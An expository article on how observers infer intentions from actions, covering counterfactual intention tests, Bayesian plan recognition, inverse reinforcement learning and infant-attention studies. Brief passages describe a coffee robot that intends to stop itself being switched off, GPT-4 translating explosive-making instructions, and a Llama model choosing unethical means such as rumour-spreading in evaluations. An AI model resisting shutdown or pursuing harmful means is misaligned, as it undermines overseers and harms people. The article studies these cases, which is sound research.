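If B is among the reference actions, securing the schools is enough to make him switch to B, which would then be worth 9. The definition therefore implies that he intends to affect only the schools, although he cares equally about the clinics. If the only reference action is doing nothing, it is as good as A only when both the schools and the clinics are secured, so he intends to affect both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this second result correct. An earlier version of the theory, by Kleiman-Weiner and others, compared an action with every alternative, so it could not produce that result.

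### The test applied to the museum

The same arithmetic applies to the passengers in the earlier examples. For each of them, riding is worth 1 in total and staying at home is worth 0. An ordinary visitor values being at the museum at 3, the ride itself at −1 and losing the fare at −1. The other passengers have the same values as before, with the fare left out for the two who have no view on it.

| Passenger | Staying off the bus if he is at the museum anyway | Staying off the bus if he spends the money anyway | What he intends |
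|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visitor | 3 | −1 | to be at the museum |
| Tourist with leftover coins | 0 | 2 | to spend money |
| Bus enthusiast | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Visitor who would rather stay at home than walk | 2 | 0 | to be at the museum |

A passenger intends an effect of riding the bus if, with that effect guaranteed, staying off the bus would be worth at least 1, the value he gets by riding. For the ordinary visitor, arriving passes this test and spending money fails it. This holds even if he is certain that he will spend money if and only if he rides, because the test depends on how he would rank losing the money without the ride, however implausible he finds that outcome. A travel assistant that adopted his intentions as its goals would therefore have no reason to steer him away from a free shuttle.

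The last passenger was a problem for Sugimoto's definition because in his worst plausible world he walks to the museum. When the reference action is staying at home, the test excludes that world and compares the ride with being at the museum without travelling.

Sugimoto's theorems already included this comparison as a preference. The traveller prefers, all else equal, not to take the bus, which means he would rather not ride if he were at the museum anyway. When arrival is the ride's only effect, this preference is the same as the counterfactual test for arrival.

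When a ride has several effects, holding all else equal means securing all of them, including the loss of the money. Someone who would then rather not ride must be riding for the sake of some effect, but the preference doesn't show which. In the theorem about spending money, Sugimoto adds the condition that the passenger would rather neither ride nor spend money than ride. Such a passenger prefers being at the museum with the fare still in his pocket to riding there. This is the test for arrival again, and the tourist fails it. An observer who knows that the condition holds has therefore already applied the test, and doesn't need the theorem to conclude that the passenger intends to be at the museum. Travel surveys ask passengers for the same comparison directly in the teleportation question.

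### Guaranteeing the outcome under another action

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) states the test more simply. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't want to burn down the garage if he were going to get the insurance money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

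The test also applies to instrumental outcomes, which an agent wants only as steps to something else. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching the robot off before it has finished. If something else ensured one of these outcomes, the robot could skip that step and do just as well. By the test, it therefore intends each outcome, including staying switched on.

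Their treatment of steps also explains how a bus passenger can intend to pay the driver without intending to be poorer. If a friend had already paid for him, he could board without paying and be at least as well off. If he were going to be poorer anyway for some other reason, he would still have to pay the fare. To represent this, a designer needs separate variables for paying the fare and for having less money afterwards.

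Ward and colleagues accept most of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach but reject the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible. They describe a recommendation program that gains whenever its user keeps watching. It gains most when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't control whether that happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program would intend the user to watch only when asleep. In their own test, Ward and colleagues instead guarantee an outcome only in circumstances where the agent's choice affects it. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes according to its own causal model.

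They also show how to use a diagram of causes to rule out candidates. An agent can intend to cause an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision through that outcome to something it values. Bob doesn't care about Alice's car, so its destruction is ruled out. A diagram isn't always enough, however. The museum passenger cares about his money, so a chain runs from the ride through spending money to his satisfaction. To rule out spending money as his reason for the ride, the observer also needs to know that he would rather keep it.

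### Inferring intentions from changed behaviour

The definition so far is subjective, since it depends on the agent's own causal model and utilities, which an observer may not know. Ward and colleagues therefore also offer a behavioural definition. The observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent behaves differently. The agent intended the outcome if it does behave differently and guaranteeing less would not have changed its behaviour.

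They prove that the two definitions agree for a robustly optimal agent, meaning one that chooses the best available action however the observer intervenes. If such an agent changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed, the alternative must now be at least as good as its original action, because the agent never switches to a worse one. The agent therefore also intends the outcome in the subjective sense.

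In the other direction, suppose that guaranteeing the outcome makes the alternative at least as good as the original action. If the alternative is better, the agent switches. If the two are equally good, the agent might not switch, so the theorem needs a second assumption, that the agent chooses the original action over the alternative only when the original is strictly better. A passenger who kept riding out of indifference after a friend offered him a lift would violate this assumption.

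Real agents meet these conditions only roughly. The behavioural definition also applies to anything that adapts. A thermostat stops the boiler when the sun has warmed the room, so by this definition it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a narrower legal definition by Duff, which requires the agent to act because it believes that the action might bring about the outcome. Some learning programs only learn which actions are rewarded and have no model of what those actions lead to, so it is doubtful that they have such a belief.

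### Tests on machine-learning systems

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Because it did not adapt to having the coin within reach, by the definition it had not been running in order to get the coin. A program trained with coins in varied places did change course, so by the definition it did intend to get the coin. For practical reasons, Ward and colleagues did not check every combination of outcomes, and they say the result for the first program shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

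Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but continued if the user said "apple".

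One of their results shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. But the added sentence also named the explosive. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until then, or the name may have led it to prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. The intervention has to guarantee the outcome without changing anything else that affects the agent's choice, which is hard to do by adding a sentence to a conversation, because the sentence usually has other effects too. For example, telling a passenger that he will be at the museum anyway could also remind him that it closes at four, which might affect his choice.

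*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the method into multiple-choice tests. For example, a user has a headache and the model can suggest a painkiller, rest in a quiet room or alcohol. The model then chooses again after being told that the user has already taken a painkiller. It scores a point for intending to help if it chooses a helpful option the first time and a different helpful option the second time. Because a model might change its answer at random, the researchers looked at scores over many questions. Within each family of models, larger ones scored higher, and the largest came close to a perfect score.

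These scores measure ability as well as intention. The researchers link the smallest models' low scores to weak reasoning, and a model that doesn't notice that the headache has been treated will repeat its advice whatever it was trying to achieve. A test of unethical means had a similar problem. In one question, a user wants a better job and the only suitable one is the boss's, so spreading rumours about the boss would help. The model gets a point if it chooses the rumours and then drops them once they no longer serve a purpose. One version of Llama, Meta's language model, had the lowest score, but it typically chose unethical actions in both situations. Its low score therefore reflects a failure to adapt and is little evidence that it avoids unethical means.

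### Finding intended effects in data

Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, asks how a researcher could identify people's intentions from data. He begins with a person who puts a coin in a coffee machine, gets coffee and loses the coin. He calls unintended effects such as the lost coin "confounding effects" because they occur together with the intended ones and a researcher can mistake them for the goal.

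His main example concerns people who practise sport. Sport makes them lose weight, which makes them fit, which helps them live longer. Sport also wins some of them medals. A researcher who thinks they practise in order to be fit has to rule out three other explanations by interfering with an effect and checking whether people still practise.

| Confounding effect | Interference | What people do if their goal is to be fit |
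|---|---|---|
| Winning medals, which is separate from being fit | Ban them from competitions | Keep practising |
| Living longer, which results from being fit | Make them smoke | Keep practising |
| Losing weight, which leads to being fit | Give them a diet without protein, so that they lose weight but don't get fit | Stop practising |

In this model of the weight-loss case, preventing people from losing weight would also prevent them from getting fit, so Compagno interferes with fitness instead. If people carry on, they may have wanted only to lose weight.

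Some of these experiments would be hard to carry out. Researchers would not be allowed to make athletes smoke, and smoking would also harm the athletes' fitness, making the result unclear. Compagno argues that existing data can sometimes replace an experiment. For example, researchers could compare people who enter competitions with people who don't, after accounting for anything that affects both how much they practise and whether they win, such as age.

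The same method could work for the museum bus. If far fewer people ride on days when the museum is closed than on otherwise similar days, most passengers are probably going to see the exhibits. Those who still come may be meeting friends on the steps. If just as many people ride when the bus is free, they aren't riding in order to spend money.

Compagno's test prevents an effect, whereas the other versions secure it. Preventing one effect can fail to reveal a goal when a person has more than one sufficient reason to act. Suppose practising has a disutility of 1 for an athlete, and fitness and medals each have a utility of 2. If officials ban her from competitions, she will still practise for her fitness, so the medals will seem not to matter to her. The researcher would have to prevent both effects at once to discover that she practises for both.

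### Objections to the test

Having several sufficient reasons, which philosophers call overdetermination, also causes trouble for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition when one effect leads to another. In an example they credit to Sander Beckers, a student studies for an exam. Studying lowers her utility by 1, good grades raise it by 10, and the job they will get her raises it by another 10. Intuitively, she intends to get both the grades and the job. But if she were going to get good grades anyway, the job would follow and she would have no reason to study. Because guaranteeing the grades alone is enough to remove her reason to study, the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job.

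Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that the model is too coarse. They add a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which depends on her grades. She would still have a reason to study if only this feeling or only the job were guaranteed, but not if both were, so she intends both. The reply works, but a designer would have to know which result was wrong before thinking to add the variable.

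Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment of the trolley problem depends on the model in the same way. In one variant, the side track loops back to the main track, and the five workers survive only because the trolley hits a man on the loop and stops. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has a single variable for both, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using one variable if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This moves the problem of closeness into the choice of variables without solving it. The test also cannot separate two descriptions of one event, such as the ticket sale described by Khaitovich and Özgün, because nobody could bring about what one describes without bringing about the other.

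The choice of reference actions is less arbitrary than it may seem, because it depends on what the observer wants to explain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including whatever the agent would do by default, which is often nothing, and sometimes what society would regard as the right thing to do. In their example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job would pay the same and please his parents. Compared with not working, he intends to earn money and to impress her. Compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way. Both answers are reasonable, since the first explains why he works and the second explains why he chose this job. Similarly, an observer who wants to know why the museum visitor left home should compare taking the bus with staying home. If the observer compares it only with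 walking, getting to the museum no longer counts as a reason, because he would get there either way.

Ashton points out that the test can require assigning a value to an outcome that makes no sense. In his example, a man bombs his own plane for the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. Applying the test means valuing the insurance payment without the explosion, and Ashton asks whether the man should get any utility from a payment in such an impossible situation. The difficulty is less serious in the museum case, because being at the museum without taking the bus is easy to imagine and to value.

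The plane example also shows why a court might want more than the test provides. The owner would still plant the bomb if the passengers were going to die anyway, so by the test he does not intend their deaths. English law can nevertheless treat such a killing as murder if death was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent, which covers side effects that are very likely if the agent acts, or if he gets what he wants. The second condition matters if the bomb has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, because the deaths are then unlikely but are certain if the owner collects the money. By this definition, the museum passenger obliquely intends to lose his fare, though an observer can ignore that when predicting what he will do next.

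Finally, an observer at a bus stop can't put the passenger in the museum to see whether he still boards the bus. To imagine the result, the observer needs to know what the passenger values, which is part of what he wanted to find out. Ward and colleagues avoid this problem only when an experimenter can change the agent's situation and shares the agent's understanding of it. Compagno's comparisons need data on many people or many days, and they show why passengers usually ride, which may not be why this one does. To judge a single stranger, the observer has to ask him or assume that, like most people, he would skip the ride if he could.

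## How strongly does an action support one goal over another?

An observer who knows about a stranger only what is true of most people can at best conclude that a goal is probable. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the amount by which an observed action should change that probability:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(action)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability that the observer assigns to the goal before seeing the action. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would perform the action. Dividing by P(action), the overall probability of the action, makes the probabilities of all possible goals add up to 1.

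Suppose a bus stops at the museum and then goes on by a roundabout route to a business district. An observer sees a woman board it and knows that she is going either to the museum or to her office. With invented numbers, the museum has a prior of 0.3 and the office 0.7. Someone going to the museum would take this bus with a probability of 0.8. Someone going to the office would take it with a probability of only 0.1, because a direct tram is quicker. The probability that she is going to the museum rises to

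(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.77

On a weekday morning, the observer might give the museum a prior probability of only 0.05. The same ride then raises that probability to 0.04 ÷ 0.135, or about 0.30, so the rider is still more likely to be going to work.

She is eight times as likely to take the bus if she is going to the museum as if she is going to the office, so in both cases the ride multiplies the odds of the museum against the office by 8. The museum becomes the more probable goal only if its prior was above one in nine. The bus takes every passenger to the museum, but being there can still be an unlikely goal. The action-effect heuristic ignores priors, so it would give the same answer on a weekday morning as on a Sunday. Sugimoto's museum theorem doesn't need priors, because what the observer knows about the traveller is already enough to identify the goal.

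### Plans that a sensible agent would follow

An observer rarely has statistics on how often people with a given goal take a given bus. Most methods instead assume that the agent chooses sensibly among the ways of reaching her goal, and use that assumption to predict which actions are likely.

Lang (2004), *A preference-based interpretation of other agents' actions*, treats support as all or nothing. A goal is plausible if the observed actions begin one of the best plans for it, meaning a plan to which the agent prefers no other. Suppose a woman leaves home and walks to the square. If she prefers shorter routes, the plausible goals are the places that have a shortest route through the square. If she only avoids steps she could leave out, some places she could have reached by a shorter route are plausible too. In Lang's example of a walker in a network of nine places, the preference for short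 routes leaves three plausible goals after one move, and the weaker preference adds several more. If the walker goes to a dead end and straight back, no goal is plausible under either preference.

Lang points out that choosing a preference order means making an assumption about how rational the agent is. The weaker order suits an agent who doesn't care about distance, or one who wants the shortest route but doesn't always find it. It also suits an observer who doesn't know how long the streets are.

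The method rules out some artificial goals. When the woman leaves home, being at the museum may be a plausible goal, but "being at the museum or at home" is not, because she had already achieved that before she left.

It can also explain an action whose obvious effect is not the goal. One of Lang's abstract examples can be illustrated with two lamps in another room and an indicator that shows whether both are on. A woman wants the first lamp on, and an observer sees her press the switch for the second. Using the heuristic, the observer would infer that she wants the second lamp on. But if she believes that the second lamp is off, switching it on lets her use the indicator to find out whether the first is on. An observer who knows her goal can therefore infer this belief and expect her to check the indicator next. Alternatively, she might believe that exactly one lamp is on, in which case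 pressing the switch would be just as useful.

Lang's method produces a set of plausible goals without ranking them. If a shortest route to the museum and a shortest route to the library both pass through the square, the method treats the two goals alike, even if far more people are going to the library.

### Comparing the costs of plans

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turn the assumption of sensible choice into probabilities. For each possible goal G, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between their costs determines the likelihood:

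P(O | G) ÷ P(not O | G) = exp(−β × [cost(G, O) − cost(G, not O)])

The two probabilities on the left add up to 1, so the formula determines both. β measures how strongly the agent's choices depend on cost. If β is close to zero, she chooses almost at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably she chooses the lower-cost plan.

The invented likelihoods for the bus can be derived by using travel time as the cost. Suppose the museum is 20 minutes away by this bus and 34 minutes by any other means, while the office is 42 minutes away by this bus and 20 by tram. The cost differences are then −14 minutes for the museum and 22 minutes for the office. The table shows the results for different values of β if the museum has a prior of 0.05.

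| β per minute | Chance of taking the bus to the museum | Chance of taking the bus to the office | Probability of the museum after she boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.97 |

An observer who thinks people care a great deal about 20 minutes will be almost sure that she is going to the museum, while one who thinks people hardly notice will learn almost nothing from the ride. According to *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020), designers set β based on how close to optimal they think the agent is. In this example, that judgement affects the conclusion as much as the timetable does.

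Ramírez and Geffner had used a criterion close to Lang's a year earlier, but that criterion ruled out every goal if the agent was even slightly inefficient. The new method allows for detours. In their main example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six targets without taking a shortest path to any of them. The method at first favours three of the targets, then two, and by the eleventh step only the true one.

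It also distinguishes between goals that the older criterion treats alike. Suppose an agent that can move only along rows and columns starts by moving up. One target is directly above it, another is above and to the left, and a third is above and to the right. Moving up begins a shortest path to all three. But the agent could also begin a shortest path to either outer target by moving sideways, which would be a detour if it were heading for the middle one. The upward move is therefore better evidence for the middle target. For the same reason, boarding a bus is stronger evidence for a destination that no other line serves.

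The formula counts only the best plan that includes the action and the best plan that doesn't, which can distort the likelihoods. If four equally good routes lead to the office and one of them uses this bus, an office worker should take the bus about a quarter of the time. The formula gives one half, because the best route by bus and the best route without it are equally good. As Ramírez and Geffner explain, the approximation is reasonable when one plan is much better than the rest.

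The method was tested on six kinds of problem, including spelling words with blocks, delivering parcels, attacking computer servers and preparing meals. A program generated the agent's actions, and the recogniser received between a tenth and all of them. With an exact planner, the true goal was always among those rated most probable once the recogniser had at least half of the actions. With a tenth, it was among them in 75 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the kind of problem. But several goals could share the top rating. In the block problems, which had 20 possible words, an average of six words shared it after a tenth of the actions, and about two after half of them.

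The exact planner needed 20 to 35 minutes for each block problem. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found needed less than a minute, but it was less reliable. Given a tenth of the actions, it never rated the true word highest, and even given all of them, it failed in 27 percent of cases. A poor plan makes a goal look harder to reach than it is, which distorts the comparison between goals. Every test gave all goals equal priors, so the results show how well the likelihoods work when no goal starts out less likely than the others.

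Solving two planning problems for each goal slows down an observer who has to keep up with an agent. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) used a version of this approach as a benchmark and found it accurate but up to 30 times slower than its own method. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still uses the approach to model an observer, in order to find plans that make the agent's goal easy to recognise.

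### Noisily rational agents

Inverse planning applies the same idea to each choice the agent makes. The observer works out how valuable each available action would be for every possible goal, assumes that the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal after each step. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed a version of this approach in 2009, independently of Ramírez and Geffner. Inverse planning can handle actions with uncertain outcomes, but the observer needs the value of every action in every situation for every goal.

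An agent who chooses this way is noisily rational: she usually does what is best for her, and her mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that this assumption fits some data on human behaviour well, but that people also make systematic mistakes, and repeated mistakes mislead the observer. For example, suppose the woman at the bus stop works at the office but takes the bus every morning because she wrongly believes that the tram is slower. An observer who starts with a prior of 0.05 for the museum and assumes that she has the same goal each day will multiply the odds by 8 each time he sees her. After three mornings, he will think it about 96 percent likely that she goes to the museum, because he treats her three choices as independent evidence when the same false belief caused them all.

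### What further actions add

Watching an agent for longer helps when the new actions fit some goals better than others. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) bases its method on how people carry out plans. The agent adopts one or more plans, and at each moment some of their steps are ready to perform. She performs one, which may make other steps ready.

Their example of two plans with the same first step can be adapted to an outing. A woman may be planning to visit the museum, go shopping, or do both. Both plans begin with putting on her coat. She then fetches her membership card if she is going to the museum, and a bag if she is going shopping. When she puts on her coat, "museum only", "shopping only" and "both" are equally likely. Each plan is part of two of these three possibilities, so each has a probability of 0.67. These probabilities add up to more than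 1 because she may be doing both.

If she then fetches her card, she is certainly going to the museum, and the probability that she is going shopping falls to 0.33. She may still be planning both, but then she would have been just as likely to fetch the bag next. "Museum only" is therefore twice as probable as "both".

If an assistant system fetches the card for her, both probabilities stay at 0.67, because the system's own action gives it no information about her plans. Goldman and colleagues represent such actions as interventions, as in the causal models behind the counterfactual test. Otherwise, the system could fetch the card on a guess and then treat the card in her hand as proof that it had guessed correctly.

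In the model, what an agent has not done can also be evidence about its goal. An astronaut on a space station opens a panel and starts a generator, either to increase the power supply or as a step towards producing oxygen. At this point, both goals have a probability of 0.64. The astronaut then checks the temperature and adjusts the thermostat but does not start the oxygen generator, the remaining step towards producing oxygen. The probability that the astronaut wants more power rises to 0.83, and the probability that the astronaut wants more oxygen falls to 0.31.

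Circumstances can change the priors before the agent does anything. In the model, an astronaut preparing for a spacewalk is more likely to want extra power, and one who has noticed a drop in oxygen is more likely to want to restore the oxygen. Goldman and colleagues also allow for actions done for their own sake. An operator with nothing else to do may glance at the thermometer without wanting to change the temperature, just as the bus enthusiast rides without wanting to be at the museum. The more common such idle checks are, the weaker the evidence a check gives that the operator wants to raise the temperature.

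### When one plan explains everything

The heuristics that van Beek examined rank a single plan above two separate ones. Probability theory supports this ranking only if basic plans with a common step are equally likely. This condition can also require plans with no common step to be equally likely. If hunting and robbery both involve getting a gun, and robbery and cashing a cheque both involve going to the bank, then hunting, robbery and cashing a cheque must all be equally likely.

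In the case of the person who gets a gun and goes to the bank, van Beek compares robbery alone with hunting and cashing a cheque. He assumes that people adopt the three plans independently. The second explanation is then more probable if

odds(hunting) × odds(cheque) > odds(robbery)

where the odds of a plan are its probability divided by the probability that the person does not have it. If each plan has a probability of 0.1, robbery is nine times as probable as the other two plans together. With more realistic figures, say 0.2 for hunting, 0.5 for a cheque and 0.01 for robbery, the innocent explanation is about 25 times as probable.

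Van Beek also examined Eric Neufeld's proposal to check whether an observation raises the probability of an explanation. This doesn't help to choose between the two explanations. Either one would make both actions certain, so seeing the actions multiplies the probability of each explanation by the same factor. The weekday bus ride shows the same limitation, since it raises the probability of the museum from 0.05 to 0.30 but leaves the office more likely.

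Van Beek was still not persuaded that every system should calculate probabilities. A course adviser can count how often students take each course, but in other domains there may be nothing sensible to count. One probabilistic system set the chance that a shopper would choose a particular liquor store at 1 divided by the number of liquor stores, and van Beek asks which stores one would include. Plans may also not be independent. If he goes to a shopping plaza to rent a video, he becomes more likely to buy a pizza there. When two explanations are almost equally probable, a tiny change in such estimates can reverse their order, so the estimates may not be precise enough to justify reporting a clear winner.

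### The circularity objection

The observer of the bus passenger assumed that she dislikes spending time on buses. If he learned this by watching her on other days, he must already have had some idea of where she was trying to go. He would then be inferring her current goal from a preference that he could infer from her behaviour only by assuming her earlier goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann state this worry mathematically. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. Her behaviour is π = p(R). Even an observer who can predict π perfectly cannot recover R and p, because any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. For instance, the planner might ignore the reward function and always produce π.

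The usual remedy for having too many explanations is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They then construct three strange explanations that fit any behaviour. Applied to the bus passenger, these are:

- She values nothing, and her planner simply makes her behave this way.
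- She values everything she does for its own sake, and always does what she values most.
- She hates everything she does, and always does what she hates most.

Each of the three explanations can be written as a description of her behaviour plus a few lines of program. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because a short program can compute the behaviour from the explanation. So all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

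The ordinary explanation is that she wants to see the museum, dislikes the ride and sometimes misreads the timetable. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that explanations like this are considerably more complex, since they must include the exact strength of each bias. For example, a full explanation would have to include why anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and nobody has yet found a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes.

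This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The ordinary explanation could be complex and still be the shortest account of her behaviour, if people pursue what they want with limited skill. A law of physics that merely listed every past position of the planets would also fit the observations, but physicists don't conclude that simplicity is a useless guide. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the case in terms of information, holding that behaviour doesn't contain enough to fix a person's biases and preferences, and that "people always do what they want" explains everything more simply. A commenter doubts this, because human behaviour contains a great deal of information. But that information would also have to single out one division between wants and mistakes.

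Even without the conjecture, simplicity gives the observer little reason to prefer the ordinary explanation to one in which the passenger is trying to avoid the museum and failing completely. A short instruction that reverses both the reward function and the planner turns the first explanation into the second, so the two are about equally simple even though they imply opposite goals.

An observer who only wants to know which bus she will take next can ignore the problem, since all these explanations give the same prediction. But a travel assistant has to decide whether to help her reach the museum or keep her away from it. Stuart Armstrong writes in his essay on preferences that people attribute preferences to one another to satisfy them as well as to predict behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a helper with no assumptions about rationality cannot limit the damage much, because whatever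 it does, some possible reward function would make the result at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an easier case, in which the observer already knows how the agent's choices depend on her reward function. It presents a proof that even unlimited data on a noisily rational agent leave a family of reward functions possible. For example, the passenger might enjoy reaching the station where she changes buses, provided that leaving or lingering there takes away as much reward as arriving gave her. The gain and loss cancel out, so she takes the same buses as someone who is indifferent to the station.

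*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that observers can remove nearly all of this remaining uncertainty by watching the agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. If a direct bus began to run, the passenger's choice might reveal whether she cared about the station. The paper also reports that some predictions about new circumstances hold whichever of the possible reward functions is correct. It also describes how an observer who already knows the reward can infer the agent's beliefs. A player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, so an observer can infer the player's beliefs from the choice of serve. Inferring rewards, in contrast, usually requires the strong assumption that the agent's beliefs are accurate.

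None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann, because in their problem the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. A passenger who reliably acts against her own goals would do so on the direct bus too. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) questions the use of Occam's razor for a different reason, arguing that even where simplicity is well defined, its relevance to practical decisions is not evident. The paper is about choosing between theories in general, but the point applies to the travel assistant, which needs to account for the consequences of a wrong guess about the passenger.

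Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people already share these assumptions, which would explain why different observers often agree about what someone wants. One example is Sugimoto's claim that people would generally rather skip an effort if its effects are already in place. Asking the passenger where she is going doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because her answer is also an action, and the observer has to assume that she usually tells the truth about what she wants.

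## Do people infer intentions this way?

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people agree about what someone wants because they share the same assumptions. Observers who agree can all be wrong, so whether people infer goals from effects is a separate question from whether their inferences are right. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people make the inference. The agents in their experiments are usually hands making scripted movements, cartoon characters or people in stories, so there is often no real goal to check an answer against.

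### Infants

Infants can't say what they think somebody wants, so researchers measure how long infants look at events. Infants lose interest in an event they have seen many times and tend to look longer at one they did not expect. In 1998, Amanda Woodward showed infants aged six and nine months a hand that repeatedly grasped one of two toys. She then swapped the toys behind a screen. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the same toy. They seemed to connect the reach with the toy more than with the place.

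Woodward found no such difference when the back of the hand came to rest on the toy. She concluded that infants at first attribute goals only to familiar actions such as grasping. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, suspected instead that the infants inferred no goal because the hand had no visible effect on the toy. They repeated the experiment with 48 infants, but had the back of the hand push the toy to a new spot.

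| Age | Infants who looked longer when the hand pushed the other toy | Infants who looked longer when it pushed the same toy in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 9 |
| 8 months | 12 | 4 |
| 10 months | 14 | 2 |

The older infants seemed to expect the hand to push the same toy again, although the action was unfamiliar. The six-month-olds did not, but the toys may have been too alike for them, since only the shapes differed clearly. In another experiment that Király and colleagues describe, Jovanovic's group used toys that also differed in pattern and texture, and six-month-olds then looked longer when the hand pushed the other toy. The original experiment is weak evidence of a change between six and eight months, because the groups were small and the effect did not differ significantly between ages.

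Woodward pointed out that the infants may instead have been surprised to see the other toy move, since only one toy had moved while they were getting used to the event. But Király and colleagues cite an experiment in which a mechanical claw grasped a toy and carried it to a new place. Six-month-olds looked about equally long whichever toy the claw took, although seeing a different toy move should have surprised them here too.

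The claw experiment also suggests that a visible effect is not enough for infants to infer a goal. Király and colleagues argue that infants need evidence that an agent can reach the same result in different ways, and infants have often seen hands do this. In a study by Bíró and Glanville, a paper tube poked a toy from various angles and made it sway. Even six-month-olds tended to look longer when the tube poked a different toy. Infants may therefore use something like the action-effect heuristic, but only for things they already treat as agents.

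None of this shows how often infants are right. The researchers had the hand push each toy equally often in the test, so an infant who expected it to push the same toy as before was wrong half the time.

### Movements that lead nowhere

Some actions, such as dancing, have no obvious effect outside the agent's own body. In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) asked what adults infer in such cases. They showed 128 people a cartoon character called Tim, who jumped, slid to one side and back, jumped again and slid to the other side. For 26 of them, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, so Tim appeared to sort the balls by colour. The others saw the same movements in an empty space.

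All 26 people who saw the balls said that Tim intended to sort them. Of the 102 who saw the empty space, 49 percent said that he intended the movements themselves, for example "to jump, and then slide". Another 32 percent assumed that he wanted something the video didn't show, such as an object above his head.

The researchers also showed each person one of two possible next moves and asked whether they had expected it. Among people who had named only the movements as Tim's goal, 84 percent answered as if they expected the left-right pattern to continue. Nearly everyone who had seen the balls expected him to break the pattern to put the last ball in the right box. In both groups, people's answers about Tim's intention matched what they expected him to do.

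People named the movements as the goal only when they thought Tim was moving on purpose. In a second experiment, with 62 people, Tim made the same movements either by himself or while asleep on a machine that pushed him around. Fourteen of 30 people named the movements as his goal in the first case, and none of 30 did in the second. To check that people weren't just describing the movements because they had no better answer, Schachner and Carey also asked what Tim was keeping secret. Nobody said it was his movements.

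A third experiment, with 154 people, tested why observers infer that the movements themselves are the goal. Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. When he only jumped towards the box, 28 of 30 people named a goal beyond the movements, usually putting the star in the box, and nobody named the movements. When he jumped towards the box, away from it and towards it again, 12 of 30 people said that he just wanted to jump about. The box was present and he ended in the same position both times, so neither can explain the difference. Schachner and Carey conclude that people treat movements as the goal when the movements are clearly intentional but are an inefficient way to achieve anything else.

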